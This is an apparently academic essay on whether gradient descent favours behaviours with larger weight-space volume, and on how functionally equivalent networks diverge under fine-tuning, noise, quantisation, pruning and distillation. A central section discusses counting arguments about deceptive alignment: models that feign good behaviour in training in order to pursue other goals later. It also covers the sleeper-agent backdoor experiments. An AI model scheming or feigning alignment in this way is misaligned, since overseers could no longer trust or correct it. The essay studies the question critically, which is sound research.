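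Mingard and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million networks on each of several two-class tasks, including classifying images and film reviews, and counted how often SGD arrived at each function. They stopped training each network as soon as it made no errors on the training data. They then estimated each function's probability under Bayesian learning, using an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. These estimates correlated strongly with how often SGD found each function, and the same held for variants of SGD such as Adam. The choice of optimiser and the batch size had smaller effects on how often each function was found. Bayesian probabilities ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD almost always found functions from the tiny fraction with the highest probabilities.

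This is evidence that volume strongly influences what SGD learns, but the test was coarse. Two networks counted as having the same function if they gave the same labels to a set of test images, so each "function" combined many different behaviours. Even a million runs give little information about how often SGD finds a function with a probability far below one in a million.

Chiang and colleagues proposed a more direct test in 2022, called Guess and Check. The method is to draw all the weights at random, repeatedly, until a network classifies every training example correctly. Networks found this way reflect volume alone, since no optimiser is involved. Chiang and colleagues reported that these networks did about as well on new examples as SGD-trained networks with a similar loss, and concluded that the effect of SGD itself was secondary.

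Peleg and Hein (2024) found in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that this result came from an unusual choice of starting weights. They produced 2,000 networks with each method, using 16 images of the handwritten digits 0 and 7. With starting weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and random guessing averaged 82.8%. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of random guessing hardly changed.

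Large weights cause the difference because they produce large scores. Once the network classifies the training images correctly, large scores make the loss very small, and the gradients almost vanish. SGD then stops improving the network while some images are still close to the boundary between the classes. Large weights don't affect random guessing, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by a positive number does not change which class has the higher score.

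This is also an example of requirement C failing, if we treat two classifiers as equivalent when they always choose the same class. Shrinking every layer's starting weights doesn't change the untrained network's choices, but it changes the classifier that SGD produces.

Peleg and Hein infer that networks that do well on new images occupy only a small part of the volume of networks that fit the 16 training images. SGD finds them much more often than in proportion to their volume, so the mean density cannot be equal for all behaviours that fit the data.

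They also varied the architecture. Wider networks did better with SGD but performed about the same with random guessing. Deeper networks did worse with both methods, by similar amounts. The result for depth fits the volume hypothesis, because a change in the relative volumes seems to have carried over to SGD. Width must have affected SGD in some other way. Neither result supports requirement B, since both changes alter the number of implementations and both affected what SGD learned. But the results don't test B in isolation, because changing the width or depth also changes which functions a network can compute.

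### Larger training sets

Random guessing is feasible only for tiny datasets, and Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) estimated volumes without random guessing, for a small network that had to separate points arranged in spirals. Among the weights that gave no training errors, those with the largest share of the volume had very high test accuracy, which rose further in deeper networks.

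Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the number of training examples explained the conflicting results. They studied networks in which every weight is either 1 or −1, so volume is the number of implementations. Their smallest network had 75,958 weights, giving 2^75,958 possible settings. They trained on 30, 300 or 600 images from two ten-class datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing).

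Since nobody could count so many settings one by one, they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to estimate how many states of a system have each level of energy. Here it estimates how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy:

1. The algorithm flips a few randomly chosen weights, usually between three and nine.
2. If the new combination has a lower estimated count than the current one, it accepts the change. Otherwise, it accepts with a probability equal to the current count divided by the new one.
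3. It raises the estimate for the combination where it ends up, which makes later visits there less likely.

Once the algorithm visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates reflect the real proportions. The longest run took 645 hours.

The results for the smallest network are below. "Random sampling" is the most common test accuracy among networks with no training errors. Gradient descent used all the training images at every step, and SGD used small batches.

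| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Across all three architectures, random sampling trailed the gradient methods by 17 to 30 percentage points with 30 images, and by 5 to 14 points with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and that volume matters more as the dataset grows. They also found that networks with no training errors had more similar test accuracies when trained on more data.

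The trend is less clear in the ratio of errors. For the smallest network on MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many test errors as gradient descent when both used 30 training images, and 2.2 times as many when both used 600. The ratio of its errors to SGD's fell from 1.6 to 1.4. All the methods improve with more data, so a gap in percentage points can shrink even when one method still makes twice as many errors as another.

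Pakman and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, who estimated volumes for larger datasets with a method from molecular physics. In many of their models, the most common test performance among networks with low training loss matched or exceeded that of carefully tuned SGD. In one case, this advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

Theory also suggests that width and depth matter. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network whose layers are matrices multiplied together. It proves that the volume hypothesis fails when the network is wide compared with its depth, and holds when it is deep compared with its width. In the wide case, gradient descent is necessary for good results on new data. The experimental results only partly match this theory. Depth helped random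 sampling on the spirals, hurt it in Peleg and Hein's study, and had mixed effects in the study by Pakman and colleagues.

If volume does guide learning, having many implementations can make a behaviour easier to learn. Pakman and colleagues explain this with Guess and Check. Suppose a random network computes the correct function with probability p. The procedure then stops after at most about 1/p guesses, so it tries at most that many functions. The number of training examples needed to rule out the wrong ones grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. A function computed by one random network in a million therefore needs about twice as many examples as a function computed by one in a thousand. A learner that met requirement B could not benefit in this way from extra implementations of the correct function.

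### Volume around a trained network

Another approach is to start from a trained network and measure the volume of the surrounding region where behaviour stays similar. Scherlis and Belrose move away from the network in random directions until its predictions have changed by a set amount, then calculate a volume from the distances. A few very long directions usually account for most of the volume, and random sampling tends to miss them. Scherlis and Belrose therefore favour directions that look flat according to information the optimiser collected. They still think the estimates are likely to be too low, but do not know by how much.

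For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated probability that a random draw from the starting distribution lands in this region is about 1 in 10^360,000,000. The volume shrank during training for this model and for an image classifier.

They then compared two versions of the image classifier. Both fitted the training images, but one was "poisoned" by also training it to do badly on a separate set of images. The poisoned network did worse on new images and ended with a smaller volume around it, although its volume was the larger of the two for much of the training. The final volumes are consistent with the idea that networks that do better on new data occupy more volume, but they do not show how often SGD would find either network.

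Scherlis and Belrose consider it "likely false" that training real networks samples exactly as a Bayesian learner would, which is the strongest form of the volume hypothesis. For example, gradient flow and Bayesian learning give different results when the loss is ½(x² + 4y²) and the starting values of x and y are drawn from a standard normal distribution. Under gradient flow, x shrinks in proportion to e^(−t) and y in proportion to e^(−4t). At time 2, the values of x are about 400 times as spread out as those of y, whereas under Bayesian learning they would never be more than twice as spread out.

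They find a weaker version more plausible, in which training reaches each region of low loss with a probability proportional to its volume, but need not resemble Bayesian sampling within the region. Training could then favour some equivalent networks within a region over others and still produce behaviours in rough proportion to volume. Such training would fail requirement A, as SGD does, and would also fail B.

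Scherlis and Belrose also suggest that the hypothesis could explain why optimisers such as Adam often do worse on new data than SGD. These methods partly correct for how strongly each weight affects the output, so they behave a little more as if they were searching among functions instead of weights. That would reduce the advantage of functions with a large volume. If the suggestion is right, an optimiser that came closer to meeting B would do worse on new data, but they did not test this.

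The total volume of a behaviour includes the volume around every network that implements it. Reordering the hidden neurons in a layer produces equivalent networks elsewhere in weight space, but only half as many if two of the neurons are identical. Comparing the volumes around two networks therefore compares only two implementations, and the behaviour with less volume around each implementation could have more in total because it has more implementations.

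Scherlis and Belrose propose a more direct measurement. They would estimate the volume of starting weights from which training arrives at a given behaviour, which is almost exactly the probability that SGD produces that behaviour. Comparing this with the volume of the behaviour itself would test the hypothesis without training a million networks.

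## Counting policies in arguments about deceptive alignment

One well-known argument for expecting deceptive policies compares the number of policies of each kind that training could produce. A capable model could have many different goals that would lead it to behave well in training, because good behaviour may protect the goal from change and let the model pursue it later. Most of these goals are not the one its developers intended, so training will probably produce a model with an unintended goal.

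The policies in the counting argument about deceptive alignment agree only on the training inputs, so they are not extensionally equivalent. The argument is about how training divides probability between different behaviours. Equivalent implementations still matter, because the result depends on whether one counts goals, behaviours or implementations.

### Two versions of the argument

Hubinger (2022) notes in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that nobody can distinguish a deceptive model from an aligned one by its behaviour in training. Which one training produces therefore depends on its inductive biases, which are its tendencies to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. For example, a network that has seen only blue shapes of one form and red shapes of another could classify them by colour or by form. According to Hubinger, such networks always classify by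 colour.

Hubinger's talk uses an analogy from the researcher Buck Shlegeris, in which God wants humans to follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he shares God's values, Martin Luther because he wants to do whatever it says, and Blaise Pascal because he fears the consequences of disobeying. Hubinger then counts the possible models of each kind and finds essentially one Christ, several Luthers and a great many Pascals, since almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to comply. He uses the count as a rough measure of simplicity, because training can more easily find a member of a larger class.

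Hubinger uses this count only if separate training runs converge on much the same solution. If the outcome instead depends on the path training takes, Hubinger compares the steps towards each kind of model. Hubinger leans slightly towards convergence, citing Mingard and colleagues' finding that SGD tends to find the functions that randomly sampled weights are more likely to produce.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls a model a "schemer" if it seeks reward in training in order to gain power later. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. A non-schemer could earn a high reward because it values the coins, something that nearly always accompanies them, or the reward itself. Each of these goals is fairly specific. A schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as it cares about the distant future. Schemers therefore outnumber non-schemers among the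 models with high reward, so, other things being equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer.

Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version of the argument to this strict count, because a count has to allow for the power of the selection process. People build cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not cars. In the hazy version, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason to think that training selects against it.

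Carlsmith also concedes that there may be such reasons. Scheming may be a poor strategy, because training could keep changing the model's goal however well it performs. Schemers also have to work out why they should behave well and watch for chances to stop, and this extra reasoning could reduce their reward. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage substantially outweighs any advantage schemers have from simpler goals. Overall, Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands its own situation, and has had standard training on varied, long, real-world tasks.

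### The overfitting objection

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks will always overfit, meaning that they fit the training data but fail on new data. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. On this reasoning, SGD should find an overfitting function because there are "more" of them, but in practice networks usually generalise.

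Suppose the input is three bits and the intended rule is to output 1 if at least two of them are 1. There are 8 possible inputs, and the training data give the correct output for 5 of them: 000, 001, 010, 011 and 101. The outputs for 100, 110 and 111 can each be 0 or 1, so 2³ = 8 functions fit the data, and only one of them is the intended rule. If these 8 functions are equally likely, the intended rule has a probability of 1/8.

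If all functions are equally likely, a training procedure can memorise its data but never generalise to new inputs. Of the 8 functions that fit the data, exactly 4 output 1 for the input 111, and this would be true whatever the other labels were. Even with 7 labelled inputs, the output for the last one would be equally likely to be 0 or 1.

Belrose and Pope discuss a larger case, in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The network generalised to pairs it had not seen, but if all functions that fit the examples were equally likely, it would on average have got only one in 19,999 of the remaining problems right.

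Networks can overfit. Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained image classifiers to do badly on images outside the training set. These classifiers were nearly perfect on the training images but less than 53% accurate on new ones, when guessing would give 50%. Networks trained with ordinary SGD reached 98.5% on new images, although many of the bad networks lay close to the path SGD took through weight space.

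Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should have equal probability if there is no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities. In the three-bit example, the intended rule has a probability of 1/8 if one lists the functions that fit, 1/4 if one lists the possible numbers of errors on the new inputs (0, 1, 2 or 3), and 1/2 if one only asks whether the network has learned the rule. Similarly, one could list every goal separately, or just "schemer" and "non-schemer".

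Belrose and Pope also doubt that goals are the right thing to count. Counting goals makes most sense if a network stores its goal separately from the machinery that pursues it, so that almost any goal could be swapped in. They consider this design inefficient and think SGD is unlikely to produce it. In their view, a goal is a convenient description of a pattern in behaviour, and cannot change unless the behaviour changes in some possible situation. A model that values paperclips and one that values staples would then count separately only if they would act differently in some situation; otherwise they would be two implementations of one behaviour.

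Carlsmith answered in the comments that explicit goals do help explain what people do, as when someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there. If future models plan in a similar way, their goals may help explain their behaviour as well as describe it.

### What the objection establishes

The overfitting example refutes any argument that treats all functions as equally likely. It does not show that deceptive policies are improbable, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Belrose and Pope's estimate that scheming has a 0.1% or lower probability of emerging spontaneously therefore requires separate evidence.

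Carlsmith defended the hazy version with an example. Bob ate out on Saturday in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing about Bob's tastes should assign a high probability to his having eaten at a Chinese restaurant. Suppose they then learn that Bob went golfing last week, although the town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting leisure venues would have wrongly predicted a cinema, but that is only weak evidence about where Bob ate. Evidence that he loves Mexican food would matter much more.

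So the success of neural networks counts against scheming only if SGD favours some property that schemers lack. Carlsmith asked what this property is. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but it might favour schemers. Belrose and Pope briefly suggest another. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. This is better evidence than a count, because it concerns what SGD favours. But it is unclear how far a tendency found in simpler tasks applies to a model that can reason about its situation. The signs of a real opportunity may also not be subtle to such a model.

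Carlsmith agreed that good evidence about SGD's biases would quickly outweigh any count. The hazy argument is a way to reason without such evidence, and it deserves more weight the less we know about those biases.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger replied in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay that one should count implementations, such as programs, rather than functions. A short program is then more probable than a long one, as in Solomonoff's prior, because a larger share of possible bit strings begins with it.

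In the three-bit example, suppose the intended rule takes 10 bits. A program that memorises the data might take 20 bits for its basic logic and 3 more for its answers to the new inputs. Each of the 8 memorising programs has a probability of 2⁻²³, so together they have 2⁻²⁰, while the program for the intended rule has 2⁻¹⁰. If no other programs fit the data, the intended rule has a probability of about 99.9% instead of 1/8, so counting programs predicts generalisation.

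Hubinger then applied the same method to deception. Suppose that every model consists of a world model, a search procedure and a goal, and that aligned and deceptive models differ only in the goal. The aligned goal takes *a* bits to specify. A deceptive model needs *l* bits to make its goal a long-term one, and *b* further bits to determine which long-term goal it has. Here are two cases with invented numbers:

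| Kind of goal | Bits for each goal | Number of goals | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned (a = 20) | 20 | 1 | 2⁻²⁰ |
| Long-term (l = 15, b = 10) | 25 | 1,024 | 2⁻¹⁵ |
| Long-term (l = 25, b = 10) | 35 | 1,024 | 2⁻²⁵ |

If *l* is 15, each long-term goal is less likely than the aligned goal, but together they are 32 times as likely. If *l* is 25, the aligned goal is 32 times as likely as all of them together. The number of possible long-term goals doesn't affect their total probability in this version, because each extra bit in *b* doubles the number of goals and halves the probability of each. The result depends on whether "some long-term goal" takes fewer bits to specify than the aligned goal. One commenter asked whether this was a counting argument or only an argument about simplicity.

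Hubinger thought *l* was smaller than *a*, and that even a complete deceptive goal was probably simpler than the aligned one, but accepted that others could dispute this. The calculation also leaves out the extra reasoning that a schemer needs. Another commenter pointed out that it counts only one non-deceptive goal, whereas many harmless goals might correlate almost perfectly with reward. With 64 such goals of 20 bits each, the non-deceptive side would total 2⁻¹⁴, twice the total for the long-term goals in the first case. Hubinger agreed that more realistic assumptions would complicate the model, and defended it mainly as a way to avoid mistakes like the one in the overfitting argument.

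John Wentworth, also in the comments, thought that Belrose and Pope had refuted a weak but common version of the argument, and that a better one would start from compression. Networks generalise because training favours compact solutions, and a general search procedure that can work towards many goals might be a compact solution to many tasks. But Wentworth said that nobody understood search or networks' biases well enough to formalise this argument, and doubted that the architectures of the time favoured such a procedure.

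### From programs to weights

Belrose saw no reason to expect results about random programs to carry over to neural networks. Hubinger was willing to count settings of the weights instead, but did not think anyone understood them well enough to do this effectively. Belrose thought the right calculation would use the distribution of the starting weights and would not really be a counting argument, because it would not assume that unknown possibilities are equally likely.

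The two sides thus agree that SGD does not give every function equal probability. But counting weight settings instead of functions does not settle whether deceptive or aligned policies are more likely. Suppose that 10,000 weight settings produce the intended behaviour, and that 1,000 deceptive behaviours also fit the training data. If 5 weight settings produce each deceptive behaviour, a uniform draw from all these settings gives the intended behaviour with probability 2/3. If 20 do, the probability is 1/3. We cannot tell which case we are in from the number of behaviours alone.

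Pakman and colleagues' measurements support Hubinger's claim that counting implementations does not predict severe overfitting, although SGD did even better than random sampling. Scherlis and Belrose found less volume around their poisoned classifier than around the normal one, but the poisoned classifier is a poor model of deception because it did badly on ordinary new images. A deceptive policy could do well on such images and act badly only in rare situations. Neither study compared the volumes of deceptive and aligned policies.

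Hubinger also cited experiments on "sleeper agents", language models that researchers had trained to misbehave under certain conditions. Further safety training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. In the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger first called this a disproof of the idea that training naturally removes such reasoning. A commenter objected that the researchers had put the behaviour there themselves, and that deception which arose in pursuit of a model's own goal might respond differently. Hubinger accepted that "disproof" was perhaps too strong, but still considered the results the best evidence available at the time. The results are evidence about whether existing deception survives further training, but they don't estimate how often training would produce a deceptive policy.

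## How equivalent policies can come apart after training

Two extensionally equivalent policies respond identically to every input as long as their weights stay fixed. But people often change a network after its original training by training it further, rounding its weights to save memory, removing parts of it, or attaching new components that read its internal activity. These changes act on the network's implementation, so they can make two equivalent networks behave differently.

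### Further training

After one step of gradient descent, the equivalent settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) of the network that outputs a × b × x no longer computed the same function. Something similar happens with LoRA, which fine-tunes a large network by freezing its original weights and adding to them the product BA of two small matrices. Training starts from the original network only if this product is zero, so one matrix starts at zero and the other at random values. The network computes the same function at the start whichever matrix is zero, but *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024) found that the two versions train very differently when the network is wide.

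Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, rescaled the attention heads of trained networks. A head compares items in its input by multiplying a "query" by a "key", so multiplying the query weights by some factor and dividing the key weights by the same factor leaves the result unchanged. Another pair of matrices in each head can be rescaled in the same way. Kim checked that every rescaled network made the same predictions as the original. In 66 tests on text classifiers, the immediate effect of a gradient step on the product of the paired weights was typically about 17 times as large as it was before rescaling.

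The equivalence is exact in these cases, apart from rounding. Experiments on networks with different training histories usually achieve only an approximate match. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, studied attempts to remove a skill from a trained language model. They trained a bilingual model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and an "oracle" of the same size on the English text alone. They then trained two students to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities on text in both languages. One student started from a copy of the bilingual model and the other from random weights.

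Both students came to match the oracle closely. Lee and colleagues then trained all three networks on Korean for 500 steps. The student that had once been bilingual quickly relearned the language, while the student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The result was the same for larger models that had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, and it held at all ten learning rates tried.

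The students were not exactly equivalent to the oracle. The average difference between their output probabilities and the oracle's fell towards zero, but only on the kinds of text used for matching. This happened for both students, so the remaining mismatch is unlikely to explain why only one of them relearned quickly.

Research on image classifiers also suggests that outputs don't reliably show whether a skill is gone. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reports that some networks scored 0% on a class they were supposed to forget, yet their ability to recognise it could still be fully restored. Restoration rates were also high for networks retrained without the class, because they still had features from pretraining. Easy restoration therefore does not prove that the unlearning method failed.

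### Keeping the behaviour and discarding the implementation

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. If the student starts from random weights, the teacher influences it only through those outputs. Two extensionally equivalent teachers therefore give the student the same training and the same chance of ending up with any particular weights. Differences between the teachers' implementations don't carry over to the student, although its own training may still favour some implementations over others.

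Lee and colleagues used this to make unlearning more durable. They first suppressed a skill with a standard unlearning method, then distilled the result into a student network with random weights. The student relearned the skill much more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases almost as slowly as a network that had never been trained on the relevant data. Distillation helped less when the teacher was poor, as with one unlearning method that left arithmetic models with only 62% accuracy on the skills they were meant to keep, compared with 80% for the best method.

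Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the teacher:

starting weights = (1 − α) × teacher's weights + α × β × random noise.

The student starts as an exact copy if α is 0, and from random weights if α and β are both 1. A larger α slowed relearning but required more training to repair the damage. At the strongest setting, the student resisted relearning as well as a network retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80% as much computation.

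The method also slowed relearning in a two-billion-parameter model from which Lee and colleagues had removed hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. But the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by 4.88% on average. The researchers suspect this happened because they distilled the model on too little text, only 0.015% of the amount used in its original training.

When a student model is distilled from a teacher, it may not copy the teacher's unusual behaviour on inputs that never occur during distillation. This is useful if that behaviour is harmful, but the student can also lose something valuable or respond badly to those inputs in some new way.

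### Noise in the weights

A small random change to the weights can also separate equivalent networks. Suppose we add independent noise with standard deviation σ to both weights of the network that outputs a × b × x, where ab = 1 and x² averages 1. The expected squared error is

σ²(a² + b²) + σ⁴.

If σ is 0.1, this is 0.0201 at (1, 1) and about 1 at (10, 0.1), which is as bad as always outputting 0. Noise in the input cannot make the two settings perform differently, because it only changes which input they receive, and both give the same output for every input.

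Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved a general version of this for networks that multiply their input by a matrix W₁ and the result by a matrix W₂. With noise in the input, the expected loss depends on the weights only through the product W₂W₁, which is the function the network computes. With suitably scaled noise in the weights, it depends on

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

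where X contains the training inputs. The first term is the total size of the hidden activity and the second is the size of the output weights.

Networks that minimise this sum all have the same pattern of similarity between the hidden activity for different training inputs. Other solutions to the same task are much less constrained. Braun and colleagues found one whose hidden activity for the training inputs, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant. Some of the solutions they compare agree only on the training data, but the least-squares solutions, a large family, all compute the same function for every input.

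They then trained eight ReLU networks to classify handwritten digits and altered them by rescaling neurons, adding neurons with no outgoing weights, or duplicating neurons and halving their outgoing weights. None of these changes affects the output for any input. But noise in the weights raised the error of all three kinds of altered network faster than that of the originals. Of the three, the networks with duplicated neurons degraded least because some of the noise averaged out.

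A fourth alteration changed only how the network responds to variation that never occurs in the training images, such as brightness in a pixel that is always black. Noise in the weights harmed these networks no more than the originals, but noise in the images did, which was possible because the two match only on images without such variation.

### The same picture with different internals

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where users bred images by repeatedly selecting the ones they liked. For a picture of a skull, Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved network into a standard layered form, then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same architecture but random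 initial weights, to copy the picture.

Left-right symmetry appears in the early layers of the evolved network and persists, but in the trained copy it appears only at the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can open the skull's mouth or close one eye, whereas changing a single weight in the copy distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's internal structure a "fractured entangled representation" because it stores one regularity in several separate pieces and mixes features that should be independent. They suspect that large language models have the same problem.

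The copy might be just as orderly in combinations of weights as the original is in single weights. To address this objection, Kumar and colleagues also changed weights in random directions, with similar results. Their evidence is mostly visual and covers only three pictures. The networks' outputs also match closely but not exactly. Training compared colours at 65,536 pixels, but the networks accept any coordinates and could differ between those points.

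Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, asked whether such differences affect later learning. Their simplest example is the function |x|. Writing ρ(x) again for the larger of x and 0, here are two ways to compute it:

- s × [ρ(x) + ρ(−x)], with s = 1
- u × ρ(x) + v × ρ(−x), with u = v = 1.

Suppose one network computes s|x| and another computes u·max(x, 0) + v·max(−x, 0), with s, u and v all starting at 1. Both networks output |x|, so they are equivalent for every x. We then train both on positive inputs only, until they output ¼x there. In the first network, s falls to ¼, so it outputs ¼|x| everywhere. In the second, only u changes, so the output for −1 is still 1. Which result is better depends on whether negative inputs were supposed to follow the same rule.

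Lehman and Stanley built networks of the first kind by hand and trained others on 101 points between −1 and 1. They then fine-tuned both on non-negative inputs, moving the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back 20 times. Afterwards, the hand-built networks were closer to |x| on negative inputs than the trained ones, if training went through at least five intermediate slopes each way. They lost this advantage when the new target was a sawtooth wave, which does not share the symmetry. The two sets of networks were only approximately equivalent to begin with, and only between −1 and 1, because the trained networks do not continue the pattern outside that range.

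Lehman and Stanley repeatedly fine-tuned networks that produced Picbreeder images, using only part of each picture. They trained each network towards a variant and then back to the original, 30 times. On all four variants that suited the evolved networks, the evolved networks preserved the rest of the picture better than the trained copies did. Every network did badly when the variant was a skull with an X painted on one side.

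The four variants came from changing single weights in the evolved networks, which could make the comparison unfair. For the skull's mouth, though, the relevant weight was not among those that moved most during fine-tuning. Lehman and Stanley also tried two variants made by an image-editing model. The evolved network changed more at first, but the copies eventually did worse (after 26 to 67 rounds, measured by pixel error).

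To get as close as they could to exact equivalence, they added neurons with near-zero outgoing weights to an evolved network, so that it still drew the same picture. In every task, forgetting increased with the number of added neurons. This is better evidence than the comparison with trained copies that the implementation matters, because the original weights stayed the same.

### Compression

Compression often replaces weights with less precise numbers. If we round each weight to the nearest whole number, (1, 1) stays the same and still outputs x, but (10, 0.1) becomes (10, 0), which always outputs 0.

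Large models show the same effect. Rotating a language model's internal activity and reversing the rotation in the next set of weights leaves the output unchanged until the numbers are rounded. *SpinQuant* (2024) tried 100 random rotations of LLaMA-2 7B, then rounded its weights and activity to four bits per number. Average accuracy differed by 13 percentage points between the best and worst rotations. Engineers now choose rotations deliberately. *OptRot* (2025), for example, chooses ones that avoid unusually large weights, which are hard to round accurately.

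Another form of compression removes parts of a network. Kim took an original and a rescaled version of a film-review classifier, ranked the attention heads in each by the size of their gradients, and removed the lowest 15%. The two versions made identical predictions before the removal. Afterwards, the original had an accuracy of 50.92%, close to chance, and the rescaled version had 94.84%. The two rankings differed on only 4 of the 22 heads to remove.

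Removing the same heads from both versions would have left them equivalent, so the difference came entirely from the ranking. One solution is to rank heads by how much the output changes when each is removed. Another is to rescale every head to a standard form before ranking. In Kim's tests, the original scaling did not affect which heads either method selected, but removing the selected heads can still hurt accuracy.

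This case had the largest gap of the 14 tests, and Kim chose the rescalings. The public models were already close to balanced. But even a mild rescaling led to a gap of about 18 percentage points on another task.

### Reuse of internal features

A new component that reads a network's internal activity can also give different results on equivalent networks. In the network that outputs a × b × x, the intermediate value a × x is x when (a, b) is (1, 1) and 10x when it is (10, 0.1). A component built to read the first value will be wrong by a factor of ten if it is attached to the second network. Braun and colleagues found the same problem when they let the weights of a linear network drift among solutions to the same task. A decoder trained on the original hidden activity soon stopped working, although the network still solved the task.

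*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that if two non-degenerate networks behave identically, a reversible linear map plus a constant shift turns one network's final-layer activity into the other's. A linear decoder retrained on the second network can therefore extract the same information as one trained on the first. But such a map can change which inputs produce similar activity. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) reports that networks with more neurons than they need can compute exactly the same function and have almost uncorrelated patterns of similarity between inputs.

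Fine-tuning for a new task also reuses old features. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The runs differed only in their random seeds, and their final losses were within 5% of each other. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each network to give the angle between two lines joining cities. Each training example used cities either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. On questions that mixed the two groups, the networks' accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

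They next took two networks that had generalised badly and trained their internal activity to resemble that of a network that had generalised well. This raised accuracy on the mixed questions to 0.28 and 0.27, whereas training the same two networks to copy the good network's outputs left it at about 0.07. As with the formerly bilingual student, imitating outputs seems to have left much of the old implementation in place.

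These networks are much further from equivalence than the others. Even after copying the good network's outputs, they agreed with it on the most likely next character only 83 to 84% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that internal features affect later learning, but it does not show that networks with identical behaviour would differ as much.

### Widening the definition of behaviour

One could reply that these networks don't behave identically if "behaviour" includes how a network responds to later training and to changes in its weights. Networks that relearn Korean at different speeds would then count as behaving differently, and the puzzle would disappear.

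This works well if we know exactly how a network will change. If it will keep learning from new examples by a fixed rule, we can treat the network and the rule together as one larger policy whose history includes those examples. Two starting settings are then equivalent only if they give the same responses after every possible sequence of examples. In this sense, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are equivalent under Path-SGD, because its updates have the same effect on both, but not under gradient descent. To meet Requirement C, a learning rule must in effect keep policies equivalent if they were equivalent at the start.

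Usually, though, nobody knows in advance what will happen to a network. We then have to choose a set I of interventions, which are operations on the weights. If F(w) is the behaviour of the weights w, two settings w and v are equivalent relative to I when

F(i(w)) = F(i(v)) for every intervention i in I.

If an intervention is random, the two sides must have the same distribution. If the set I contains only "do nothing", the condition is ordinary extensional equivalence. Adding an intervention to I can split an equivalence class but never merge two. The table shows four equivalent settings of the network that outputs a × b × x.

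| Intervention | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (2, ½) | (½, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | x | x | x | x |
| Halve both weights | ¼x | ¼x | ¼x | ¼x |
| Add noise with σ = 0.1 (expected squared error) | 0.0201 | 0.0201 | 0.0426 | 0.0426 |
| Set the first weight to 1 | x | −x | ½x | 2x |

Halving the weights separates none of the settings, noise separates them into two pairs, and setting the first weight to 1 separates them all. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes a similar choice for internal representations. Two representations can be equivalent if only the observed outputs have to match, but not if the outputs also have to match after someone intervenes on the system.

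The widened definition therefore replaces one equivalence relation with many, and results for one set of interventions need not hold for another. Two networks that relearn Korean at the same speed may relearn chemistry at different speeds. The hand-built networks for |x| had an advantage when the slope changed, but not when the target became a sawtooth. Some comparisons also become harder to define, because insertion sort and merge sort, for example, have no weights to add noise to. One would first have to decide which changes to one program correspond to which changes to the other.

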